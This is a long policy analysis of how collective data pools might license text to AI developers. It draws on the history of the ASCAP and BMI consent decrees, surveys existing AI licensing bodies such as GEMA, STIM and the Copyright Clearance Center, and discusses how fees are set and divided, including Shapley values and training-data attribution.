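A pool could charge a developer a share of its revenue, or a fee per work, token or unit of computing. Suppose a pool supplies one million articles of 1,000 tokens each, or one billion tokens in total. A large developer with revenue of $2 billion uses the articles to train a model with 400 billion parameters, and a small developer with revenue of $10 million uses them to train a model with 8 billion parameters. Each developer runs the text through its model once. Training a standard language model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The prices below are invented.

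| Basis | Price | Large developer pays | Small developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.1% | $2,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Works | $0.50 per article | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Tokens | $0.50 per 1,000 tokens | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Computing | $400 per 10¹⁸ operations on the pool's text | $960,000 | $19,200 |

A fee set as a share of revenue is easy to collect and adjusts automatically as a developer grows. But it charges developers for things the owners did not supply, such as better software, and it yields nothing from a company that gives its model away. Justice Stevens's 1979 objection also applies, because the fee reflects the customer's ability to pay rather than the value of the text.

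A price per work makes sense if the works are roughly alike, as songs are, but it would pay the same for a three-line forum post as for a long novel. A price per token corrects for length and gives the developer a reason to leave out text it does not need, though it rewards padding. The parties would also have to decide whether a developer that trains on the same text four times pays once or four times.

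Computing is the weakest of the four bases for a fee. In the example, the large developer pays 50 times as much as the small one for the same articles, only because its model is 50 times larger. The large developer paid for the extra chips, so the owners would collect a fee on something they did not provide, much as ASCAP tried to with MobiTV's phone plans. A more efficient training method would also cut the owners' income even if their text was just as useful.

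An American court that followed the 2026 concert decision might not choose freely among these. It would look first at how existing licences set their fees, and most large deals between developers and publishers have set an agreed total for a fixed number of years. It would be safest to set a yearly sum and use token counts only to compare archives.

### Two possible benchmarks

OpenAI's deal with News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post*, is an obvious candidate for a benchmark for court-set fees, because both companies entered into it voluntarily and it covers text similar to what other newspapers would sell. García puts its reported value at $250 million over five years.

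It is a weaker comparison in other respects. The deal lets OpenAI display News Corp's journalism, including current articles, in answers to users, so only part of the money pays for training. The reported total also includes credits for using OpenAI's technology, which may be worth less to News Corp than their list price. García describes such deals as exclusive. If this one is exclusive, some of the money pays for keeping the archive from OpenAI's rivals, which a pool that must license everyone cannot offer. OpenAI was also one of the largest buyers in the market, so the price may reflect its bargaining power as well as the value of the text.

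Anthropic's settlement with book authors is larger but much less useful. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated copies, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Rio Times, 2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

If a pool of authors presented $3,000 as the going rate for training on a book, the figure would fail the first part of the benchmark test, because the Anthropic settlement does not cover a comparable right. The judge had already ruled that the training itself was fair use, and the settlement gives Anthropic no permission to train on the books in future. The company was paying to avoid a trial at which statutory damages could have been far higher. Under the judge's ruling, it could lawfully have bought and scanned a second-hand copy of each book for a small fraction of $3,000. A voluntary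 licence such as HarperCollins's would be a better guide to the price of training on a book.

### A fee worked from the News Corp deal

Suppose a pool of regional newspapers asks a court to set a yearly fee for one large developer. The pool has half as much usable text as News Corp, and the licence covers training only. The judge finds that 60 percent of News Corp's price was for displaying articles and for a live feed, and that there is a 40 percent chance that training needs no licence. All of these proportions are assumptions.

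| Step | Calculation | Yearly fee |
|---|---|---|
| Reported price per year | $250 million ÷ 5 | $50 million |
| Remove display and the live feed | 40% of $50 million | $20 million |
| Adjust for the amount of text | half of $20 million | $10 million |
| Discount for the chance that no licence is needed | 60% of $10 million | $6 million |

The owners could reasonably object that taking off another 40 percent in the last step counts the legal risk twice. OpenAI signed the News Corp deal in 2024, while it was fighting copyright suits that could have gone either way, so it presumably offered less than it would have paid if it had been certain to need a licence. The better figure therefore seems to be $10 million, unless the developer can show that the News Corp price did not already reflect that risk.

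A clear ruling on fair use would change the calculation again. If the $10 million already includes a 40 percent discount and the courts decide that training needs a licence, the fee should rise to about $16.7 million ($10 million ÷ 0.6). If they decide that it does not, the pool could charge only for what a developer cannot get by copying, such as clean files. A rate court for training data could also decide the legal question itself instead of discounting the fee for uncertainty. The music rate court decided such a question in 2009, when it ruled that a mobile phone company needed no licence from ASCAP for customers' ringtone downloads because a download was not a public performance.

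The parties would probably argue longest over the split between training and display. The $10 million figure assumes that display accounts for 60 percent of the News Corp price. It would fall to $5 million if display's share were 80 percent and rise to $15 million if the share were 40 percent. A judge could order the companies to produce the contract under seal, and any separate prices in it for training and display would be much better evidence than an economist's estimate.

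## The debate over reforming the ASCAP and BMI decrees

ASCAP, BMI and the music publishers complain that the decrees hold fees below market value. The Justice Department has considered changing the decrees twice since 2014 and left them unchanged both times. Broadcasters, streaming services, hotels and bars want to keep the rules because two organizations still set joint prices for most American music. Some of the most sought-after songwriters have moved to societies that the decrees do not cover.

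### A song with three owners

ASCAP and BMI asked for the first review. They wanted the Department of Justice to allow partial withdrawal, speed up the resolution of fee disputes and let them license other rights along with performance rights. In its closing statement, the department said that these requests had exposed a more basic disagreement over whether an ASCAP licence lets a bar play a song that ASCAP's members only partly own (Department of Justice, 2016).

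Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla write a song together. Ana owns half of it and belongs to ASCAP, Ben owns 30 percent and belongs to BMI, and Carla owns 20 percent and belongs to Global Music Rights. Under American copyright law, any co-owner may give a nonexclusive licence to the whole song without asking the others, as long as she shares the money with them. Unless the co-owners have changed this rule by contract, ASCAP can sell a radio station a full-work licence, which is the only licence the station needs to play the song. Under fractional licensing, ASCAP licenses only Ana's half, and the station also needs licences from BMI and Global Music Rights to play the song legally.

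For decades this hardly mattered, because most large users bought licences from all the main societies and paid each roughly in proportion to its share. If the station values the song at $100 a year, it might pay ASCAP $50, BMI $30 and Carla's society $20 under either system.

Fractional and full-work licensing differ when Carla's society asks for more. If the station has already paid the other two, it cannot get that $80 back. Under fractional licensing, it would lose the whole song by refusing, so it might pay up to $100 for Carla's fifth. Under full-work licensing, it could refuse and rely on its ASCAP license. The song would not be much cheaper, because the department expected ASCAP to charge such a user for the missing shares and add an administrative fee, but the owner of a small share could no longer block the song.

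In August 2016 the Justice Department refused to change the decrees and announced that they already required full-work licences, which cover a whole song even if ASCAP or BMI represents only some of its owners. It relied on the decrees' references to licensing "works" and "compositions", and on the Supreme Court's praise in 1979 for the immediate access that a blanket licence provides, which a licence to half a song does not. A film producer who cannot clear a song can choose another, but a bar does not choose the music on its television and might have to switch the television off. There was also no authoritative database of who owned each song, and writers sometimes had not settled the credits when a song was released.

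Songwriters and publishers objected strongly. Sony/ATV, a large music publisher, had told the department that licensing only one's own share was a long-standing custom. If co-writers had agreed that none of them could license the whole song, ASCAP and BMI would have to drop it. Writers also feared being paid through a society they had not chosen. The department answered that two societies could each license the whole song while paying only their own members. It gave the industry a year to adjust, which was a lot to ask because the co-owners of every song with a restrictive contract would have had to renegotiate that contract or have the song dropped from the catalogue.

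BMI went to court immediately, and six weeks after the department's announcement, Stanton (2016), in *United States v. Broadcast Music, Inc*, held that BMI's decree neither required full-work licences nor prohibited fractional ones. The Second Circuit agreed in *United States v. Broadcast Music, Inc* (2017). The decree covers songs for which BMI has "the right of public performance", and copyright law lets owners divide that right. Fractional licensing was apparently common in 1994, when BMI and the government last amended the decree, and they could have banned it then. The judges would not add a duty merely because it might serve the decree's purpose.

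The Second Circuit's decision concerned only BMI, although ASCAP's decree has similar language. It was a summary order, which does not bind later courts as precedent. The court also declined to consider whether fractional licensing harms competition, and told the department to seek an amendment or bring a new antitrust case if it thought so.

A court would have no decree to interpret for a new data pool, so it would have to rule directly on the pool's effect on competition. The department's argument would then carry more weight. A pool that sells incomplete rights has a weaker claim to the defence that succeeded in 1979. It could still argue, as the Second Circuit reasoned in BMI's case, that its licence saves the buyer from negotiating separately for all the shares it includes.

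### Old rules in a changed market

The department opened its second review in June 2019, as part of an effort to end more than 1,000 old antitrust judgments. ASCAP proposed replacing both decrees with identical ones that would expire after a "reasonable" period. Until then, the societies would still have to accept only nonexclusive rights, license anyone who asked, submit to the rate court and offer alternatives to the blanket licence.

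ASCAP argued first that antitrust law had changed. In 1941 courts were suspicious of exclusive contracts, charging customers different prices, and a dominant firm's refusal to deal. They now generally accept these practices unless someone shows harm to competition. ASCAP cited a 2004 case involving the telephone company Verizon, in which the Supreme Court held that a firm does not break the law merely by having a monopoly and charging a monopoly price.

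This criticism is fair when applied to the rule against charging similar users different prices, which few sellers have to follow. It is less persuasive when applied to the decrees as a whole, because Verizon was a single company, while ASCAP sets one price for the songs of many competing owners. ASCAP also relied on its court victories from 1979 onwards, but judges ruled that way partly because the decrees protected buyers. If the decrees ended, a bar could still sue under ordinary antitrust law, but it would have to meet the burden of proof that the television stations failed to meet in 1984.

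ASCAP's other main argument was that the market had changed. Songwriters could choose among four American societies, and customers such as Google, Amazon and Comcast were many times larger than ASCAP. The economists Thomas Lenard and Lawrence White agreed, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Lenard and White to DOJ*. They wanted the department to plan the transition carefully, make sure the industry developed comprehensive ownership databases, and then end the decrees.

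iHeartMedia replied that the relevant facts were the same as in 1941. The broadcasters' trade association took the same view in NAB's *U.S. Government Decree of Music Licensing Consent Decrees End with No Action*, which called the decrees "critically important" and saw no discernible change in the market. That overstates the case, since streaming alone changed a great deal. But the number of societies is poor evidence of competition over price. A radio station cannot replace ASCAP's licence with BMI's, because each society has songs and shares of songs that the other lacks. The societies compete mainly for songwriters, and one way to win songwriters is to promise them higher fees.

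ASCAP's better argument is that some customers, such as Google, are large enough to protect themselves in a negotiation. But restaurants are not, and ASCAP's proposal would eventually have removed their protection too. This supports a narrower decree for small users more strongly than it supports having no decree.

Later changes in radio fees could support either side. In August 2025, ASCAP agreed to higher rates with a committee representing almost 10,000 commercial stations. BMI made its own deal with the committee the same month and called it its "largest rate increase ever" for radio, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ASCAP sues four radio groups*. The decrees evidently do not prevent fees from rising, but an increase does not show whether the new rates match free-market rates.

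Users also argued that they had built their businesses around the decrees. In 2016, the department gave this as a reason for keeping the decrees, though it said it would prefer that Congress replace them with a broader law. ASCAP's transition period would partly address this concern by giving users time to prepare, but it would not help a bar that still had to buy licenses from the same few societies afterward.

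### Five-year reviews

Makan Delrahim, the head of the department's Antitrust Division, closed the second review on 15 January 2021 without changing the decrees. The division had received more than 800 comments and held a two-day workshop. In *Statement of the Department of Justice*, Delrahim (2021) put the two societies' share of the market for performance licences at about 90 percent and acknowledged that many people still saw the dangers that had led to the decrees.

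Much of the statement nevertheless favoured the societies. Delrahim wrote that perpetual decrees were not the right way to set prices, that songwriters should receive market rates and that compulsory licensing was "not the answer". He recommended a review every five years, and suggested that more competition or more direct licensing might justify loosening the rules.

Matthews and O'Neill (2021), the heads of the two societies, said in *An Open Letter* that they were disappointed by the result but would rather keep the decrees than risk something worse. Some music users had asked for stricter rules, and the societies feared that Congress might impose compulsory licences or that they might lose their victory on fractional licensing. Bart Herbison of the Nashville Songwriters Association International said in MusicRow's *Music Industry Responds To DOJ Consent Decree Review Ending Without Action*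 (2021) that repeated reviews would leave businesses uncertain, and that he would support them only if the stated goal was to eliminate the decrees.

The five years ended in January 2026, and the department does not appear to have opened another review. Ending a decree has also become politically harder because the Music Modernization Act requires the department to notify Congress before it tries.

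### Societies outside the decrees

The decrees bind only ASCAP and BMI, so a songwriter can escape them by joining another society. SESAC has offered that choice for decades. Irving Azoff and Randy Grimmett founded Global Music Rights (GMR) in 2013, and it represents just over 175 songwriters. Music Business Worldwide's *Global Music Rights and Music Choice settle 95-song copyright case* (2026) reports that a 2024 deal with a private equity firm valued GMR at $3.3 billion. BMI estimates that GMR's catalogue has roughly 100,000 works, compared with more than 20 million for ASCAP. But GMR's catalogue includes songs by Bruce Springsteen and Billie Eilish, which a radio station would find hard to avoid playing.

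Global Music Rights, which operates without a decree, sued Music Choice, a supplier of music channels to cable television, after the company's licence expired at the end of 2025. It alleged that Music Choice had deliberately let the licence lapse and kept playing 95 songs despite a warning (Global Music Rights, 2026). It sought the maximum damages of $150,000 a song, or about $14.25 million, and the two sides settled within two months on undisclosed terms. If the songs had been in ASCAP's catalogue, ASCAP's decree would have let Music Choice apply for a new licence and keep playing them while a judge set the fee.

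Global Music Rights had brought four similar cases since 2022. None reached trial, and at least three ended with the broadcaster taking a long-term licence. The society can reasonably say it was enforcing its members' rights against companies that had not paid. But a station that thinks the price is too high has to stop playing the songs or risk ruinous damages.

Societies without a decree are still subject to antitrust law. The broadcasters' suit against SESAC ended in a settlement that gave them much of what the decrees provide. Radio stations brought a similar suit against Global Music Rights through the Radio Music License Committee, which negotiates for them. The committee accused the society of monopolizing "must-have" songs that stations could not avoid playing and charging unreasonable fees, according to MLex's *Antitrust litigation*.

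In December 2016 Global Music Rights (GMR) responded with its own antitrust suit. It alleged that more than 10,000 radio stations, with over 90 percent of the industry's revenue, had colluded to underpay songwriters, according to Competition Policy International's *GMR sues radio cartel alleging unfair payment of songwriters*. The Justice Department filed a statement supporting GMR on the law of price fixing, according to Radio Online's *U.S. Department of Justice Sides With Global Music Rights*, which strongly favours GMR. The two sides settled in 2022, so no court decided whether GMR was an illegal monopoly or the committee an illegal cartel.

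The countersuit is relevant to AI developers, who may also want to negotiate as a group if a data pool quotes them a joint price. But an agreement among buyers on what they will pay is as vulnerable to a charge of price fixing as an agreement among sellers.

### What users and songwriters told the Copyright Office

In September 2024, three members of the House of Representatives asked the Copyright Office to look into the growing number of societies. The U.S. Copyright Office (2025) replied in November 2025 with a summary of more than 5,000 comments. Over 4,600 were nearly identical and came from ASCAP songwriters, so the totals don't show who was right. The Office said it was reporting the commenters' views, not making recommendations.

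The users' main complaint was that they now pay more for the same music. A committee of television stations said that when members of the existing societies formed the core of a fourth, stations had to buy a fourth licence to get the coverage that three had given them before. In principle, the older societies should have lowered their fees when they lost the songs, but the hotel industry's association said that they never do.

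ASCAP answered that users now pay the true market value of some songs, and that catalogues have grown. The broadcasters replied that stations were not playing more music. Neither side's comments, as the Office reports them, include the figures needed to settle the dispute. The rate court takes account of each society's share of the music, so the complaint is probably more justified for a small hotel, which pays a standard fee, than for a company that can afford to go to court.

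Songwriters and publishers welcomed the new societies because they can choose the one that pays fastest, offers the best service or gets the highest rates. The streaming services' association doubted that this helps songwriters overall, partly because each additional society has administrative costs. Representatives of radio stations and film studios added that societies outside the decrees typically require writers to give them exclusive rights. If so, a user who dislikes a society's price cannot get a license from the songwriter instead.

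Buying every licence does not guarantee complete coverage. The First Church of Christ, Scientist pointed out that copyright owners do not have to join any society. An association of independent venues cited an unpublished study in which performers had written 94 percent of the songs they played in small venues, and said that many of these performers belonged to no society.

Two of the newest societies, AllTrack and Pro Music Rights, drew the sharpest criticism. BMI complained that users could not search AllTrack's catalogue without knowing two facts about a song, such as its title and its writer. AllTrack said one was enough. Pro Music Rights claimed two million works and 7.4 percent of the market. BMI questioned whether all the works were real songs, citing titles such as "goodish mesothelioma", and said the catalogue reportedly included AI-generated music. After the Office mentioned Pro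 Music Rights in a public notice, the society's parent company announced that the government had officially recognized it, but the Office denied doing so.

ASCAP and BMI run a shared database, Songview, which SESAC and Global Music Rights agreed in 2025 to join. Broadcasters complained that it carries a disclaimer against relying on it legally. Some users therefore want societies to lose the right to statutory damages if they fail to keep their data current. The societies preferred existing laws against fraud and unfair business practices, and noted that 27 states already have laws specifically about performing rights organizations.

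A group of artists' advocates suggested that if the Office ever considered a remedy, it could take the more modest step of protecting venues that have licences from the four main societies but accidentally host a performance of a song from a start-up society. The advantage is that the burden would fall on the newcomer, which knows what it represents, rather than on a bar that may never have heard of it. But the protection could entrench the four existing societies, because users would have less reason to buy from a fifth.

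### Designing rules for data pools

Suppose a court requires the two largest data pools to license every developer at a supervised fee. A group of medical publishers, whose text is hard to replace, earns $1 million a year from one of them. If the publishers left, they could refuse to license and hold out for more. If they improved on the pool's rate as much as Global Music Rights improved on BMI's old rate in the concert business, they would earn about $3 million a year, so they would probably leave. The supervised pools might gradually lose their most valuable members and be left with the web pages that developers can most easily do without.

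Applying the rules only to pools above a certain size would not solve this, since Global Music Rights has a tiny fraction of ASCAP's songs. It would be better to require every pool of competing owners to publish its catalogue and leave members free to license directly. Courts could set fees for any pool, large or small, if developers cannot realistically replace its data, though someone would have to decide which pools meet that test. Leaving part of the market unsupervised also has some merit, because judges can use its prices as evidence when they set fees for the rest.

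Licenses from several pools may also fail to cover all the rights in a work. A newspaper page might contain an article by a freelancer, an agency's photograph and a chart from another publisher. Suppose that 90 percent of each kind of owner belongs to some pool, and that owners join independently of one another. A developer that buys from every pool has complete rights to only about 73 percent of such pages (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The missing owners may not appear until after training, so a pool should mark the works it can license only in part, or promise to cover any claims those owners bring. It should also check for machine-generated filler, which is even easier to produce as text than as songs.

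Any supervision needs a plan for ending it. ASCAP told the department in 2019 that, under a policy going back 40 years, antitrust decrees should end within ten years. ASCAP's own decree has lasted 85 years. It continued because users depended on it and the industry could not agree on a replacement, and nobody had to prove every ten years that it was still necessary. A five-year review still lets supervision continue by default, as the department's apparent silence since January 2026 suggests.

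Supervision of a data pool could instead start with a ten-year limit, which a court could extend if developers showed that they still had no practical way to buy the data elsewhere. Licences in force when supervision ends should run to the end of their terms, so that no developer suddenly loses its rights to a model's training data. The time limit would give the pool's members a reason to make direct licensing work, because that would be their best evidence that supervision could end.

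## The bodies that now license works to AI developers

Several collective rights bodies already offer AI licences, without waiting for special rules for data pools. They sell permission for three uses: training, retrieval and internal business use. Training includes fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of works. In retrieval, an AI system looks up documents while it answers a question. Internal business use covers, for example, an employee who pastes an article into a chatbot at work.

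Most activity so far concerns retrieval and internal use, and none of the bodies appears to have sold a training licence to a leading developer. Copyright owners have a reason to publicize licences even before anyone buys them, because a working market can count against a fair use defence. Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025), a running list from a group that represents copyright owners, presents the licences as evidence of "robust and expanding licensing markets", although offering a licence does not show that anyone has bought it.

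### Payment for use in AI answers

The Internet Licensing Collective is an American nonprofit that licenses web publishers' content. It launched under that name in November 2026 with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms, according to *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). It was previously called the RSL Collective, after Really Simple Licensing, a software-readable format that lets websites state their terms for AI use. *RSL’s AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026) reports that members pay no dues, can join one month and leave the next, and may make their own deals. The collective plans to cover its costs from licence money, as ASCAP does.

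The collective's first customer is Yahoo Scout, a search engine that answers questions with AI. According to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026), Yahoo pays a blanket fee set as a percentage of revenue, and the percentage rises as revenue grows. Doug Leeds, the collective's co-founder, would not disclose the amount.

Yahoo was an unusual first customer because Veseling had listed it in April among the publishers the collective represented. Yahoo may therefore get back some of the money it pays. A rate court would have good reason to discount this price as a benchmark.

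The Yahoo deal covers content used in Scout's answers, not training. RSL Collective does have a training licence, the *Collective License*. Under it, a site owner adds a line to its robots.txt file and earns a royalty whenever an AI application uses the content "to generate a result". In another version, the owner receives links instead of money. Basing payment for training on output will be hard to administer because nobody can easily tell which training documents contributed to an answer.

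The emphasis on licensing works for use in AI answers matches the wider market. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 such deals, finds that training is becoming less common in them. The right to use works in answers is also safer to sell while the courts have not settled whether training is fair use.

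Guaglione reports that on the day of the Yahoo announcement, the analytics firm Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could pay publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. The estimate comes from an economic model, not from prices anyone has paid, so it is closer to a starting point for negotiation than to a forecast.

### Licences that cover training

The Copyright Clearance Center is the American collective whose photocopying licences helped publishers win the Texaco case. In 2025 it announced a licence for training AI systems that the customer will offer to others, which can include a public chatbot (Copyright Clearance Center, 2025). The licence is voluntary and nonexclusive, and it covers certain outputs of the trained model. It gives customers rights to reuse content they already buy or subscribe to, but does not supply the works themselves (Copyright Clearance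 Center, 2026). The Center quotes a fee on request and does not appear to have named a customer.

The British scheme would supply the text as well. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) is developing it with two member organizations, one for publishers and one for authors. CLA first planned to launch the licence in the third quarter of 2025. Tobitt reported that in March 2026 the publishers' organization was still asking publishers to opt in and provide works for an online store, where developers could get text for training and retrieval. The law firm Wiggin said the organizations and developers would put the licensing framework in place after that.

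The scheme covers only text. A CLA representative told the UK Parliament that many rightsholders cannot yet reach the market for direct deals. The scheme is for them, but it still needs a developer that wants to license small publishers' works. Letting publishers opt in after the collective has negotiated terms can reduce their risk. News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025) notes that some collectives do this.

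Music societies were quicker to set a price. GEMA, which represents songwriters and publishers in Germany, introduced its licensing model for generative AI in September 2024. GEMA's *Two components* sets the first fee at 30 percent of the developer's net income from the system, with a minimum royalty. This fee covers both initial training and fine-tuning. The second component covers later use of the AI-generated songs. GEMA has a separate licence for tools that help musicians with tasks such as transcription but do not generate new music.

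GEMA's 30 percent share of net income covers only the compositions. If record companies asked for the same share for their recordings, a music generator would owe 60 percent of its net income before paying for computing or staff. This is the problem Cournot described, in which separate sellers of complementary goods together charge more than a single seller would.

GEMA has some leverage because it won a German case against OpenAI over song lyrics. In its transparency report, GEMA describes the ruling as a "high opportunity" for more income, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Germany’s GEMA paid out $1.3B to rightsholders in 2025, up 1.4% YoY*.

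The Swedish society STIM launched its first AI licence in September 2025. It partly addresses Cournot's problem by bundling compositions with recordings from a selected catalogue, although STIM's *License for AI services* says later licences might not bundle the two. Developers pay a mix of licence fees and revenue shares, CDO Magazine reported. The first licensee is Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make covers and AI-generated songs. STIM launched with what it called "a deliberately limited repertoire" to test the licence in a controlled setting, according to Music Business Worldwide.

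The licence requires a new agreement if the developer retrains its model. That protects songwriters from selling permanent rights for one small payment. It also weakens the developer's position at renewal, because by then it has customers it would lose if the talks failed. A developer would therefore want the first contract to include a formula for the renewal fee.

### Licences for use inside companies

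Four of the bodies have extended their existing business licences for copying and sharing articles to cover AI use. The Copyright Clearance Center did so first, in July 2024, and its customers may even train AI applications as long as the use stays internal, according to an interview published by WIPO. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that the center added similar rights to its licence for American universities in July 2026.

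In Britain, Copyright Licensing Agency licences that began or renewed on or after 1 May 2025 cover workplace use of generative AI. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* (2025) warns that the terms restrict how customers may use the outputs.

VG WORT, the German society for authors and publishers of text, followed on 28 May 2025, when it announced a licence for companies based in Germany and their subsidiaries abroad (VG WORT, 2025). It worked on the licence with a subsidiary of the Copyright Clearance Center. The licence covers works in German, English and several other languages, and many subscribers are in chemicals, pharmaceuticals, medical devices and finance. The society's members had voted for such licences in June 2024, and Politik & Kultur stressed at the time that they were not meant for large AI providers such as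 the maker of ChatGPT.

Australia's Copyright Agency began licensing news articles for use in AI prompts in May 2025. Its *Extension to Annual Business Licence for news media content in prompts* (2025) excludes training and does not let the outside provider of an AI tool keep the material. The agency planned to add other kinds of content in mid-2026. In March 2026 it began asking members about licences for retrieval, fine-tuning and training (Copyright Agency, 2026).

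These licences were the easiest to sell because the customers already had accounts and cared about legal safety. A drug company would much rather pay a little more for a licence than argue with a medical publisher over what its chemists typed into a chatbot. But the money comes from AI's users, not its developers. The drug company pays for its prompts even if the developer paid nothing to train the chatbot on the same journals.

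### Standards groups and marketplaces

Some organizations with similar names or aims do not license anything. SPUR, a coalition of news publishers that includes the BBC and the *Financial Times*, works on common standards for how AI companies use journalism. The RSL format is also only a standard, and a website can use it without joining the RSL Collective. The collective's *written evidence (AIC0023)* to the British Parliament describes the format as a layer that could carry out whatever licensing and payment rules a government chose. Another organization, RSL Media, has changed its name to the Human Consent Foundation to avoid confusion. It lets people register whether AI may use their work, voice or likeness, but its *Protect Human Creativity* explains that "we are not a licensing organization".

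These groups face less antitrust risk than a collective, because publishers can agree on how to express a price in a file without agreeing on the price itself.

Technology companies run marketplaces as well. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, lets a site charge crawlers for each page they request. Microsoft opened a marketplace in 2026 where publishers set terms for the use of their content in AI products. Such a marketplace works much like the online catalogue of songs that critics of ASCAP have proposed.

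Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that Google has been expanding a programme that pays publishers according to the value of their content to its AI products. Google is the buyer in this market and also runs it. If Google also measures the value, a publisher that disagrees with the result can do little except leave. A collective could at least audit the figures on behalf of thousands of members.

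### How the bodies compare with ASCAP

The newer bodies offer some of the protections that ASCAP's decree gives its members and customers. In the table, "unclear" means the answer depends on the terms of particular contracts.

| Body | Nonexclusive | Open to every developer | Same terms for similar users | Outside settlement of fee disputes | Published division of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
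| ASCAP, for comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rate court | Yes |
| Internet Licensing Collective | Yes | No known duty | No known duty | None known | In outline |
| Copyright Clearance Center | Yes | No known duty | No known duty, fee by quote | None known | Unclear |
| UK scheme | Yes | Developer can challenge a refusal | Yes, by law | Copyright Tribunal | Unclear |
| VG WORT | Unclear | Internal use only | Yes, by law | Arbitration board, then courts | Yes |
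| GEMA | Usually no | Yes, by law | Yes, by law | Arbitration board, then courts | Yes |
| STIM | Unclear | Limited launch | Yes, with an exception for new services | Courts | In outline |
| Copyright Agency | Yes, for planned AI licences | No training licence yet | Unclear | Copyright Tribunal | Yes |

The American bodies leave their members free but promise little to buyers. If the Internet Licensing Collective quoted a start-up twice the percentage that Yahoo pays, the start-up would have no special court in which to challenge the rate. This might not matter while the collective is trying to attract customers, but it would if most useful websites joined.

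In Germany, songwriters normally give the collecting society GEMA exclusive rights, so a developer cannot buy the same rights from them directly. In return, German law requires a society to license anyone on reasonable terms and to publish its tariffs. EU law still lets members withdraw whole categories of rights, which is close to the partial withdrawal that American courts stopped in ASCAP's case.

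Germany also lets a user that disputes a fee use the works before the fee is final if it pays the part it accepts and either deposits the rest or pays it under reserve. If GEMA asks for 30 percent of €1 million and the developer thinks 10 percent is fair, the developer can pay €100,000 and deposit the other €200,000. Songwriters therefore run little risk of losing the money if the developer goes bankrupt before the decision, although a start-up may struggle to find the deposit.

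Equal treatment is less certain for new products. A 2014 EU directive requires objective and non-discriminatory terms, but a society need not treat its deal with a new type of online service as a precedent for others during the service's first three years. STIM could therefore give Songfox an experimental price without having to offer it to everyone. In those three years, a developer could release several generations of models under prices that nobody else can claim.

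### Dividing the money

A collective that charges one fee for all its members' works has to decide how much of the fee each member gets. It could base each share on how many works the member supplied, how often AI systems use those works in answers, or an estimate of how much the works improved the model.

Suppose a collective has $800,000 to divide among two newspapers, A and B, and a medical publisher, C. A supplied 600,000 articles, B 150,000 and C 50,000. The developer's system drew on A's articles for 200,000 answers, on B's for 500,000 and on C's for 100,000.

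Contribution takes longer to work out. Suppose that on their own, newspapers A and B are each worth $400,000 to the developer, and C is worth $300,000. The two newspapers overlap, so together they are worth only $500,000. Either newspaper with C is worth $700,000, and all three are worth $800,000.

If the collective paid each member only what the developer would lose without it, A and B would get $100,000 each and C would get $300,000. That would leave $300,000 undistributed, because the developer loses less from dropping one newspaper when it still has the other. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, distributes the full amount by adding the members one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each adds. Of the six possible orders, A comes before B in three, where it adds $400,000, and after B in three, where it adds $100,000, so it averages $250,000. The same is true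 of B. C adds $300,000 in every order.

| Basis | Newspaper A | Newspaper B | Medical publisher C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works supplied | $600,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Uses in answers | $200,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Estimated contribution | $250,000 | $250,000 | $300,000 |

Paying by the work is cheap and predictable, but it rewards members for adding filler. Paying by use favours whatever people ask about most, and it depends on records that only the developer has. Contribution is by far the hardest basis to measure, but it seems the fairest for training, since a rare medical archive may improve a model a great deal even if few people ask about medicine.

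The Internet Licensing Collective pays by use and adjusts the payment for how the AI system used the content and whether it credited the source. Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, quotes an example in which a publisher might earn less when a system uses its content to check a fact than when the system displays detailed election results and credits the source. Payment by use should work reasonably well for retrieval because the software can log every document it fetches. Disputes will probably be about how much to adjust the payment for each kind of use, since a document can change an answer completely without appearing in it.

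Australia's Copyright Agency divides licence fees into fixed, broad shares. In its May 2026 distribution of business licence fees, newspaper and magazine publishers received 52 percent, which included the money for AI prompts. Another 40 percent went to a pool for books, journals, magazines and websites, 7 percent to writers and 1 percent to artists, according to Copyright Agency's *Annual Business License May 2026* (2026). Fixed shares are crude, but members can see them in advance, and nobody has to inspect an AI model to work out how to divide the money.

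Licence fees often bypass writers, a problem Rijo (2026) discusses in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*. Setting money aside for writers also helps with this, but better measurement would not solve it if journalists' contracts gave their newspaper all the rights.

### What attribution can measure

Attribution is the attempt to trace a model's output or ability to particular training data. The simplest method looks for copied words. OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, can search more than 4 trillion tokens of training text in a few seconds for exact matches with a model's answer. A match doesn't show that the model learned the words from that page, which may be one of many copies, and the tool misses anything the model has paraphrased.

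Comparing models trained with and without a source gives more direct evidence. But calculating exact Shapley values for 30 members this way would require training more than a billion models, one for every possible combination of members. Sampling some of the combinations requires far fewer, but training even a few dozen large models would cost more than most collectives will ever collect.

Small effects are also hard to distinguish from chance. Fan and colleagues found a drop of only 1.4 percentage points on *New York Times* questions even after removing every blocked website, and that drop was within the range of chance. One small publisher might account for a tenth of a point at most. Detecting that reliably would take roughly 1.6 million questions if the two models' errors were independent, and fewer if they tended to miss the same ones. Two models trained on identical data can also differ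 by that much just because training started from different random numbers.

Influence methods use a model's internal calculations, rather than retraining, to estimate how an output would have changed if a certain document had counted for slightly more or less in training. Anthropic researchers applied one to models with up to 52 billion parameters in 2023. For the outputs they tested, the most influential 1 percent of training passages accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total influence. A royalty system based on these estimates would therefore have to split much of the money into an enormous number of tiny payments, or pay only for the most influential passages.

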